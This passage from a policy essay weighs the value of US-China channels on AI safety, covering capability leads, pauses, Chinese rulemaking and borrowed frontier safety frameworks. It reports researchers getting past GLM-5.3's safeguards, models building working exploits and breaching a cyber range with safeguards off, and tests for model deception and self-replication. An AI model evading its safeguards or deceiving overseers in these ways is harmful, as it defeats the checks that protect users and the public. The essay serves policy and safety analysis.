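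The American lead could shrink if Washington allowed more chip sales to China, or if Beijing decided that the most advanced models matter more than it had thought. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that large chip exports would cut the advantage in compute from between ten and thirty times to about two. China's delegates in Geneva asked for looser chip controls, so any official channel will put pressure on a policy that the lead partly depends on. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, calls China's apparent disbelief in superintelligence an unstable assumption, because the Communist Party has often moved huge sums quickly towards whatever it judges strategic.

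Neither decision would close the gap at once, since new data centres take time to build. If the dangerous period comes before 2029, American labs will probably still be ahead when it starts. Their advantage in capability may even have grown, with the lag in months unchanged. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 1.7 times as long. If progress sped up so that this length doubled every two months, the same lag would mean tasks more than four times as long.

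### Danger from a follower

Some dangers are relative, such as one country's army having better AI than the other's, and a longer American lead can reassure an American who fears this. Others are absolute, meaning that they depend on what a model can do, regardless of who leads. A model that can guide an amateur through making a lethal virus is just as deadly if a lab in San Francisco has a better one. The leader reaches each dangerous ability first, but the follower reaches it some months later and, if it publishes the weights, cannot take them back.

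Hacking falls between the two, because defenders can use the leader's model before attackers have a comparable one from the follower. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A head start of a few months helps less against a virus, because protecting a population is harder than patching software.

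GLM-5.3 shows how much harm a model from a lab behind the leaders could do. Z.ai thought it dangerous enough to delay releasing the weights by two weeks for more safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, then used simple techniques to get past the released model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have also found the model dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry had it study fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of compute, it built an attack that could read the files of anyone who opened a web page. GLM-5.3 is still much less capable than the leading models. The security firm Irregular found that it could complete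 only three of 13 complex attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* is probably right about misuse. Anthropic can watch what customers do with Mythos and cut them off, but nobody can do that to a gang running GLM on its own computers.

The measured gaps allow a guess at when a given ability will reach such a gang. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run, with no human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) explains that the network had strong security controls and that its designers had planted no way in. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so the result is a good guide to what a downloadable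 copy would do but a poor one to what OpenAI's customers can do. Adding Barry's six to seven months to November gives May or June 2027. Raschka's three months would give February, and the eight to ten months on private benchmarks, July to September.

In the one precedent, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues count both among the models that can build complete attacks on their own, which would put the delay at under five months. But if Barry's figure is measured back from August, GLM-5.3 only matched the closed models of January or February, which came before Mythos. The later dates for Zero Energy are therefore more believable than February. However, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, solved the same network, so the delay may have started before November, which could keep the date from moving later.

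If Chinese officials told Z.ai and Moonshot to withhold their weights, the best downloadable model on Raschka's index would be American: Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the frontier in December, compared with 93 for Kimi. A deal that bound only Chinese companies would therefore delay downloadable models by about three months, at least in general ability. A longer delay would need American rules as well. According to an article in Lawfare, the whole effort to keep such models from bad actors is unwinnable, and the time should be used to build better defences. Three months may be worth having for that purpose, but using a channel to Beijing this way would avert less harm than the danger of open weights suggests.

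The premise that danger comes from the leader is more plausible for loss of control. A lab that builds a new kind of model will be the first to see its unexpected behavior, and a follower could learn from the leader's mistakes, but only if somebody tells it about them. A lab that repeats the leader's work six months later without knowing what went wrong could lose control of its model in the same way.

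### How long a pause can last

Slowing down can mean anything from running a few extra tests to stopping altogether. If a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, then spending 2% more on each training run to pay for extra tests shortens America's lead by only three to six days. Strange Loop Canon objects that such burdens compound, arguing that Facebook's lawyers are about 2.5% of its staff but slow the company down by much more than that. Even if safety rules added 10% to training costs, the same conversion gives a loss of two weeks to a month. American companies can accept that delay without any assurance from Beijing.

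Suppose instead that the leader halts all training while the rival carries on, and that the two had been advancing at the same speed. A rival that needs no help from the leader catches up after as many months as it was behind. But followers train their models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation), and they read the leader's papers or steal its secrets. If a share c of the rival's progress depends on fresh help of this kind, and the help ends when the leader stops, a rival that was G months behind needs G ÷ (1 − c) months to catch up.

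| Lead when the pause begins | Rival copies nothing | Half its progress is copying | Three-quarters is copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 36 months | 72 months |

The three leads are Raschka's figure, the top of Barry's range, and the middle of Alexander's. The last two columns favor the leader, because the help from copying doesn't end as soon as the leader pauses. A rival three months behind a model that is already on sale can keep distilling it until it catches up. Even if half the rival's progress comes from copying, it may therefore catch up in three months and only then slow down. After a year-long American pause, it would be about four and a half months ahead, compared with nine months for a rival that copied nothing.

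Dependence on copying thus limits how far a rival can pull ahead, but it delays the rival in catching up only if the leader keeps its best work secret. It is uncertain how much Chinese labs depend on American ones, but the gap has held steady even though Chinese labs have much less compute, which suggests that they depend on them a good deal. Strange Loop Canon doubts that theft explains much of China's progress, though distillation and published research could explain much of it without any theft.

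A three-month pause is long enough to fix a known fault and test the repair, but too short for a research problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. A careful government would also want to restart before its rival caught up, so a three-month lead would allow a pause of less than three months. With an eighteen-month lead, America could pause alone for a year. The measured gaps are much closer to three months, so a president who wanted a long pause would have to persuade Beijing to join it or accept losing the lead. The fourth premise therefore holds for extra testing but not for a long halt, which is the case where people most want to talk to China.

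### When a lead makes links more useful

Suppose the sceptics are right and the lead is large. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the government left behind would not simply accept defeat. It would have a reason to stop its rival from building a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The government could start by spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and end by bombing data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that governments make clear which acts would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and consider inspections.

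A large American lead makes an agreed pause less necessary, but it also gives China more to fear, so America has more reason to explain what its labs are doing. Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the lead. The lead in compute matters as well as the lead in models. An official in Beijing may feel safe enough if he sees that the Chinese model Kimi is three months behind. If he looks at Huawei's chips, which are four years behind, he may decide that China will lose unless it acts soon.

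Critics doubt that the standoff would work as the paper describes. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) argues that governments can't see enough of each other's progress, have no clear threshold for attacking, and can't be sure that sabotage would stop a project for long. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) warns that a government could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imagined one.

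These objections affect the value of a link differently. If sabotage achieves little, a sensible government is less likely to try it, so a link is less likely to be needed for this purpose. But if governments can't see what their rivals are doing, a mistaken attack becomes more likely, and information that both sides trust becomes more valuable. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Governments sometimes attack on poor information, so Arnold's worry is a reason for links even if the standoff never becomes the stable system that Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for.

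The argument also depends on China's leaders believing that superintelligence is possible and near. Alexander says they don't, because otherwise they wouldn't be so calm about being a year or two behind. If he is right, they have little reason to sabotage anything, but an American visitor could give them one by convincing Chinese officials that superintelligence is close and that America will have it first. This risk belongs in D, the harm that a link does. It is a reason to choose carefully what visitors say, but hardly a reason to avoid visits, because Chinese officials can read what American companies publish about their plans.

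It is also hard to reassure Chinese officials with words alone. An American official would say that his country's labs aren't seeking dominance even if they were. His Chinese counterpart will also remember that in September President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. A channel can carry evidence that makes the official's claim believable, such as safety test results or an invitation to inspect a data centre, but somebody in Washington first has to be willing to provide it.

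## The argument that Chinese decisions come from the top

Evidence that would reassure Beijing helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Sceptics doubt that the Chinese people foreigners usually meet can pass it on. They think a handful of leaders around Xi Jinping make every important decision, and that those leaders listen to few Chinese experts and no foreigners. If so, a foreigner could spend years getting to know professors and mid-level officials without changing anything China does.

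It is largely true that a few leaders make the biggest decisions. It is much less clear that nobody else shapes what they decide.

### Evidence from the 2026 talks

Xi has made some major decisions himself. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) says Xi decided to cancel the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group after Jack Ma, the founder of its affiliate Alibaba, criticised the government. Xi also associated himself with the pandemic policy that kept major cities locked down for months.

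The official AI talks of 2026 seem to fit this pattern, since the two presidents agreed to hold them and left the work to their economic envoys. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, reportedly helped Bessent set up the talks before the Beijing summit, although the finance ministry has little to do with AI policy. The official account of Bessent's September meeting with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade, with one sentence on AI at the end.

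Chinese scholars describe the relationship in much the same way. An essay from Fudan University before the May summit described presidential diplomacy as having an "irreplaceable strategic guiding role". Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the long gap in official talks remarkable. Xiao's centre kept meeting Americans throughout the gap, so a sceptic could cite it as proof that governments will wait for their presidents however long scholars talk.

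This is good evidence of who opens official talks, but weaker evidence of who decides what China wants from them. On the American side, the talks also began with the president, who handed the work to his Treasury Secretary, yet few people conclude from this that experts can't influence American AI policy.

### How one rule was made

Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has traced how China's AI rules came about. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. It starts with a change in the world, such as a new app or a scandal. Xi's priorities and the party's ideology then determine whether officials treat the change as a problem, and which solutions they rule out. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over the remaining solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, ministries and party bodies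 bargain over the proposals and turn some of them into rules. Proposals can move back and forth between the layers.

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) links the origin of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what each user of an app sees next, to the rise of Toutiao, which had become China's most popular news app by 2016. That December, the founder of its parent company told a magazine that Toutiao didn't need an editor-in-chief and shouldn't teach its users values. The Communist Party has always wanted to choose which stories lead the news, and its main newspaper, the People's Daily, rebutted him in an editorial the same month. In September 2017, the newspaper's website published attacks on such algorithms on three consecutive days. In April 2018, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), made app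 stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

So far, these events fit the sceptics' account. But the officials were clearer about what they disliked than about how to write a rule against it. In early 2019, the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee. The committee, led by a think tank under the industry ministry and two research institutions, held workshops with academics and the big internet companies. People outside government first entered the process here, by invitation. The CAC also raised the subject with the party leadership. In December 2020, the party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms on a long list of things to regulate by 2025, along with deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI). The order formally came from the top, but the Central Committee was approving the CAC's own proposal.

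Other outsiders influenced the rules without being consulted. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps set such short times that riders ran red lights, and some died. The article, which relied on years of research by Chinese sociologists who had drawn on American scholars, caused a public outcry. The draft rules of August 2021 required companies to protect workers whose pay and hours are set by algorithms. The CAC's concern about news would never have led it to delivery riders, and advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article was the reason for this requirement.

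The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and it asks some of them to write parts of it. One expert mentioned New York City's directory of algorithms, a possible model for the registry created by the algorithm rules that took effect in March 2022. The ban on using algorithms to stifle competitors appeared only in the final version of those rules, after the competition regulator had joined as a signatory, so that agency probably added it.

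Sheehan concludes that Chinese AI rules have not been dictated from the top. His evidence is good, because he could match provisions to earlier proposals and ask some of the advisers about them. But he worked backwards from finished rules, so he found the ideas that had succeeded, and a funder would also want to know how many failed. The government's openness also had limits. Police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes even as officials took up the riders' complaints, and foreigners influenced the rules only indirectly, through Chinese people who had read their work.

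### From news feeds to loss of control

Setting rules for delivery apps is very different from deciding whether to halt the training of a dangerous model. In 2023 Sheehan thought the debate on AI rules was unusually open because the questions were new and technical, and no ministry had spent decades defending its interests in the area. There is hardly any room for public debate on a subject as sensitive as Taiwan. AI has since become central to China's economic plans and its rivalry with the United States, so there may be less room for debate than there was in 2021, especially about pausing training.

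Some catastrophic risks have nevertheless entered the policy process. In September 2025 two bodies under the CAC published a framework covering both the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. One of the two, the standards committee TC260, is using it to guide new technical standards. In 2023 the CAC began to hold up the registration of AI models until it was satisfied that they were safe. A draft standard that October set out tests for a model to pass before registration, including acceptable answers to over 90% of politically and socially sensitive questions. A test for loss of control could become a condition of release in the same way, though the CAC has so far used its powers mainly to police political content.

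The National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 covers AI security incidents, which gives officials another reason to prepare. But they may not be preparing for a runaway model. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official could take "AI security incident" to mean a large data leak.

Xi's statements have become more specific, though they still don't make clear what he fears. In 2018 he said that China must make AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's two dozen top leaders, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for the same systems and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening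 ceremony*).

Experts probably helped supply those words. In 2019, the year after Xi's first statement, an expert committee attached to the science ministry included "safe and controllable" in its principles for AI. In 2021 the same committee called for AI to be always under human control. Its chair was Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Sheehan thinks principles from the ministry's committees influenced the language of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023. In 2026 Xi used almost the same phrase as the 2021 document. The phrase is too common to prove that he got it from Xue's committee, but the sequence is what we would expect from the funnel. The leader set a vague goal, experts made it more precise, and their version became safe for him to say.

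Xi's words can also block a proposal. In the Shanghai speech, he urged countries to encourage open source before he mentioned risk. Sheehan writes that no Chinese AI policy will directly contradict what Xi has said he wants. A proposal that companies such as Z.ai withhold the weights of their most dangerous models would therefore need careful wording, perhaps as an exception for models that help terrorists.

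### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to the British and American government AI safety institutes. This is the clearest case of Chinese experts using foreign contacts to get something from their government on catastrophic risk.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits the institute to a small group that includes Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Fu Ying. All three are at Tsinghua and were well connected before they began building it. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said that AI would certainly eliminate humanity if nobody did anything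 about it. Fu, the former vice foreign minister, runs the centre that meets with Brookings.

Foreigners gave China both a model for an AI safety institute and a reason to create one. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023 at a summit in England that China attended. In June 2024, at a conference in Beijing, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute in response to comments by Max Tegmark, an AI researcher based in the United States. By then, the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of such institutes for November 2024. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed their government to create one.

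Several parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of the new institute. The government avoided choosing a winner by forming an association of existing organisations, which appeared three months after the meeting that had prompted it. This counts against the claim that Chinese leaders ignore foreigners. But the foreigners told Chinese experts what joining an international group would require, and those experts told the government. The foreigners didn't have to persuade anyone in the leadership that AI might kill everybody.

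China committed little to CnAISDA. In mid-2025 the association seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and about £50 million a year. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", reversing the order in the Chinese name. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as more of an engagement platform than a supervision system. Some of its members test models, but the association itself doesn't. Sheehan has heard that it sits under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, but he can't tell whether it has any power beyond what its members already had.

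A sceptic could fairly say that Beijing gave foreigners someone to talk to but kept the power elsewhere. The association would still be useful if it made its founders more influential in China. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have, because the Politburo held a study session on AI two months after the launch. The timing is weak evidence, because party leaders had already called for a system to supervise AI safety at a meeting in July 2024, and the same growing concern could explain both the association and the study session.

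### Who holds power over AI in Beijing

No Chinese agency is in charge of dangerous AI models. The table, based on Sheehan and Asia Society, shows how the work is divided.

| Body | Its part in AI policy | Its weakness as a partner in talks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding rules, and registers models | Looks inward and has little practice with foreign officials |
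| Planning agency (NDRC) | Coordinates the ministries and promotes the use of AI | Isn't a technical agency |
| Science ministry | Advises leaders on where the science is going, and funds research | Has only an indirect role in the rules |
| Industry ministry | Sets industrial standards, and its think tank tests models | Mostly supports rules that others lead |
| Foreign ministry | Represents China in talks on AI governance | Can't direct the other bodies and has few technical staff |
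| Police, intelligence service and army | Handle cybercrime, spying and military uses | Many of their key people rarely meet foreigners |

Asia Society calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test a frontier model are not the people who can give a company orders. The United States has the same gap. Its testing centre, CAISI, examines models only by agreement with the companies and can't stop a release. Sheehan adds that the Chinese officials who are best at dealing with Americans often have little power, and that powerful officials often have little experience of foreigners or interest in them.

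The gap partly supports the sceptics, because a visitor to the foreign ministry or a laboratory at Tsinghua is not talking to anyone who can stop a release. But it also means that the leaders depend on other people. Xi can order that AI stay under human control, but someone from a standards committee or a university will have to tell him, or the officials who carry out his order, which tests a model must pass. Asia Society expects that approval from the two presidents will produce a channel but not a lasting process if agencies can't follow it up. The incident line is an early example, because it still has no public definition of an incident.

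The top and middle levels of government are also more closely connected than they appear. He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of the American talks with Bessent, used to run the NDRC, and his protégé runs it now. If Sheehan's information about CnAISDA is right, the NDRC sits above that association, which Fu, Yao and Xue built, so He Lifeng has strong ties to the agency above it. The CAC is also connected to the top, because it answers to a party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Asia Society thinks the CAC's warnings about AI are likely to reach the top leaders quickly.

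### Why a closed system can still reward links

The sceptics' argument combines how hard it is to get an idea to the leaders with how much the idea would change if they accepted it. Concentrated power increases both the difficulty and the effect. The difference a link makes, q₁ − q₀, is roughly the chance that it gets an idea adopted times how much adoption would improve the odds of a good outcome.

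Suppose one country has five regulators, each responsible for a fifth of its AI companies. A visiting expert has a 10% chance of persuading the one regulator she knows to require a safety test, so on average her visit brings the test to 2% of the companies (10% of a fifth). In another country, a single leader decides for every company, and she has only a 2% chance of persuading him through his advisers. Her visit there also brings the test to 2% of the companies on average, because she is five times less likely to succeed but success covers five times the share of companies. If she were only three times less likely to succeed, the channel to the centralised country would be worth more.

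Nobody has measured these chances for China. The effect of a decision is clearly large, since the CAC removed the country's most popular news app from the app stores with one order. Access is harder to judge. The most open route for a foreigner is probably through scholars and technical institutes that already advise the CAC, and at each extra step the idea may be dropped or its meaning changed. An idea that fits something Xi has already said, such as early warning, should have a much better chance than one that doesn't, such as a treaty to halt training.

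Concentration also raises D, because careless talk about superintelligence can do more harm. Other American agencies and Congress can push back if a visitor alarms one agency, but if Xi came to share the visitor's alarm, the whole Chinese system would follow him.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 a pessimist could make a strong case that people in China who worried about AI catastrophe reached nobody in power. Most members of their online forums were expatriates or people living abroad, who wrote in English and repeated Western arguments. Concordia AI was the only group of any size, and it was still trying to build a field. With the American government cutting off China's access to chips, it was hard to imagine a scientist urging a friend in the Politburo to limit AI because some Americans had proposed it.

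The pessimist was right about the forums, but ideas about AI risk spread through people with official standing, who didn't need to import a foreign movement. They included leading Chinese academics who signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. By July 2025, Concordia AI was publishing a framework for managing frontier risks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed safety commitments drawn up by the industry alliance that the CAC also used for its work on algorithms.

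Chinese leaders still talk far more about growth than about catastrophe. This is easy to forget when reading collections such as *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development. But warnings about catastrophe now appear in publications that officials read. In July 2026, Xue told the People's Daily that losing control of AI was its most worrying risk, and that people must avoid a stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers. In the same interview, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, Xue praised Xi's foresight and said that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for a pause.

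An interview with a professor carries less weight than the newspaper's attacks on Toutiao did, and even those came four and a half years before the algorithm rules took effect. At that pace, a rule on self-improving AI would arrive in early 2031. But China can move much faster after a shock. Regulators finished their first chatbot rules eight months after ChatGPT's release. A frightening accident at a Chinese laboratory would probably hurry them too, and they would have to write the rule with whatever ideas their advisers already had.

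## The argument that China follows Western rules

Many of the ideas those advisers already have came from abroad, and the sceptics' remaining argument builds on this. It assumes that Chinese regulators and labs adopt Western safety ideas, and that they do so without anyone approaching them. If both are true, people who want safer AI in China should try to influence Washington, Brussels and the American labs, and let Beijing copy the results. An extra channel to Beijing would then add little, because q₀, the chance of a good outcome without it, would already be high.

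Some people who make this argument warn that influencing the American debate can also have bad effects in China. If Washington announced a Manhattan Project for AI and boasted of the military lead it would bring, Chinese leaders would probably start to think about AI in the same way. Direct efforts in China could also backfire. An American foundation that sent millions of dollars to AI safety groups at Chinese universities might look like a foreign influence operation, and a crackdown could leave Chinese researchers worse off. That risk belongs in D, but it comes more from funding than from meetings, so someone who worries about it can still favour unofficial dialogues.

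### What China has borrowed

While the CAC was preparing its rules on algorithms and deepfakes, Chinese academics, journalists and companies were following foreign debates on the same subjects. Sheehan found that the regulators were willing to adapt ideas from a "geopolitical friend or foe". Some of those ideas reached the regulators through lobbying. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, an internet company with an interest in AI-generated media, published a report describing American and European proposals on deepfakes alongside China's rules. In it, the institute urged people to replace the word "deepfake" with the milder "deep synthesis". Chinese state media had never used the term before the report, but in January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of its draft rules.

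Other borrowing is harder to prove. The expert who told the CAC about New York City's directory of algorithms may have inspired China's registry. But Liu Deliang, a Chinese law professor, had called for a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. China also has a long habit of registering things, including the colour of each car. Even if China did copy the idea from New York, its registry serves a different purpose. New York's directory covers algorithms that city agencies use, so that citizens can watch their government, while China's registry covers algorithms that companies use.

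The borrowing is plainer on catastrophic risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the promises that twenty companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess their frontier models for severe risks, decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable, and hold back any model they couldn't keep below that level. Three of the twenty were Chinese: MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, which closely mirror the Seoul promises, according to AI Frontiers. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. A new version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Five more companies signed it, but DeepSeek did not.

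Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework the same month. Its form came from Western companies. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, which promised to apply safeguards specified in advance if tests showed that a model had a certain dangerous ability. The Shanghai framework sets two thresholds for each danger. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger protection, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk that can justify stopping development or release. The dangers include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, much like those in OpenAI's policy. The main difference is that the Shanghai framework is a voluntary template for other developers, while Anthropic and OpenAI wrote policies for their own models.

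Shanghai AI Lab then applied the template in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), testing 18 Chinese, American and French models for seven kinds of risk, including deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. AI Frontiers points out that the laboratory used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. The laboratory used it only for two benchmarks of how well a model acts as an agent, one of which consists of problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. It ran most of its other tests of general ability on OpenCompass, a Chinese platform.

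The choice of risks is better evidence of foreign influence than the choice of software. The laboratory cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR, an American nonprofit that tests models, on what counts as a "frontier" risk. Chinese institutions had previously done little work on several of these risks. The laboratory has continued this work, and its February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), uses more complex cyberattack scenarios.

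### What China wrote for itself

None of these documents is binding in China, and the West had much less influence on the rules that Chinese companies must obey. Sheehan credits China with the first detailed, binding regulations on some of the most common uses of AI. Its rules on deep synthesis, which require companies to watermark AI-generated content, date from November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since August 2023, any company offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion has had to register it and pass a security assessment. The company must also show that its model upholds "core socialist values". The European Union didn't adopt its AI Act until 2024, and California enacted its law on frontier models in September 2025.

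| Chinese document | Closest foreign model | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis rules, 2022 | Partly the foreign proposals that Tencent summarised | Companies must watermark AI-generated content |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | No Western law yet in force | Companies must register models and pass a security assessment |
| AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | The Seoul promises | Nothing in law |
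| Testing standard for generative AI, 2025 | Mostly China's own 2023 measures | Nothing directly, but it spells out how to meet the measures |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Western companies' safety policies | Nothing |

The table suggests that China borrows Western ideas on catastrophic risk but writes its own laws on content. The testing standard covers 31 categories of risk, such as banned content, discrimination and unfair business practices, and Zhang and colleagues judge that China's measures mainly address such harms rather than catastrophes. A sceptic can accept this, because the argument doesn't require China to borrow its content rules too. But the argument holds only if the borrowed ideas change what Chinese labs do, and so far none of them has the force of law.

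That could change. Zhang and his co-authors, who work at Tsinghua, Tongji, Fudan, Oxford and Williams College, propose that regulators require frontier safety policies as part of China's emergency planning. Regulators can also act on a new danger without a foreign rule to copy. When an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators quickly restricted it in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data.

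The World AI Cooperation Organization is the clearest sign that Beijing wants to do more than follow Western rules. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Roytburg notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that none of the 29 is a major Western democracy. Eight more countries soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

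Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that the agreement covers only civilian AI. Members are supposed to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to address risks together. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it, and a member can leave with a year's notice. The only firm duty he describes is paying an annual contribution, though he thinks the organisation could later adopt binding principles.

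This is good evidence that China wants to write rules for other countries. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the organisation's first priority is helping developing countries build and use AI. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says most members have limited technical capabilities. These members have few frontier models to govern, so any rules on such models would mostly apply to China. Those rules could also contain many Western ideas, even though China founded the organisation.

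### How the ideas travel

Sceptics are right that China can borrow some Western safety work without channels to its policymakers, because a researcher in Shanghai can read Anthropic's safety policy or download Inspect independently. In November 2025 a research institute under China's industry ministry reported on tests of fifteen code-writing models and referred to risk frameworks from the EU, Britain and leading AI developers, which its staff could have found online.

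Other ideas spread through meetings. Chinese companies could sign the Seoul commitments because the organisers had included them. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. AI Frontiers thinks many in the audience there were hearing about topics such as technical verification for the first time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote together, is the most recent example. It draws on workshops in Paris and Shanghai. FAR.AI, an American research organisation, co-hosted the Shanghai workshop.

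Concordia AI appears in most of these cases. It co-wrote both frameworks, and it chooses which foreign ideas to present to Chinese developers and adapts them. If China borrows because a few such organisations read English, attend the conferences and have contacts in Beijing, then the sceptics' high q₀ depends on channels that already exist. Closing those channels could do a lot of harm even if adding another would help little.

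Separating the effect of reading foreign research from that of meeting foreign researchers would require cases where one happened without the other. The US government may have created such a case in March 2025, when it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. The listing doesn't forbid scientific contact but is likely to discourage it, according to AI Frontiers. Reading is probably enough if the academy's safety research has kept pace with foreign work since then, but contact matters if it has fallen behind that of similar Chinese institutes. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

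Z.ai and DeepSeek offer a rougher test. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and has since helped to write a public framework. DeepSeek did not sign, but has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. It looks as though companies can learn to test for extreme risks from published documents, but need more contact before they routinely tell outsiders about the tests. However, two companies are a very small sample, and Z.ai may have gone to Seoul because it already cared about safety.

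Similar wording is poor evidence of either. Roytburg noted that when Xi called for human control of AI at the White House in September 2026, he echoed almost word for word what speakers had told the UN Security Council a day earlier, but Xi had already used the phrase in July. Timing would be more informative. Seven months passed between the Seoul promises and the Chinese commitments, and almost two years between Anthropic's first policy and the Shanghai framework. If Chinese documents usually appear soon after meetings, however old the Western originals are, the meetings probably matter.

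Some knowledge is never published. A lab that tests whether its model could help someone make a pathogen is unlikely to publish its best questions, because they might help people who want to make one. An extra channel could add more for this kind of knowledge than for published ideas, but discussing it is also riskier because it could be misused.

### What there is to follow now

The advice to work on Washington depends on Washington producing something worth copying. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing and doesn't directly mention testing. Beijing would have to weaken its own registration system to copy the order. In September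 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

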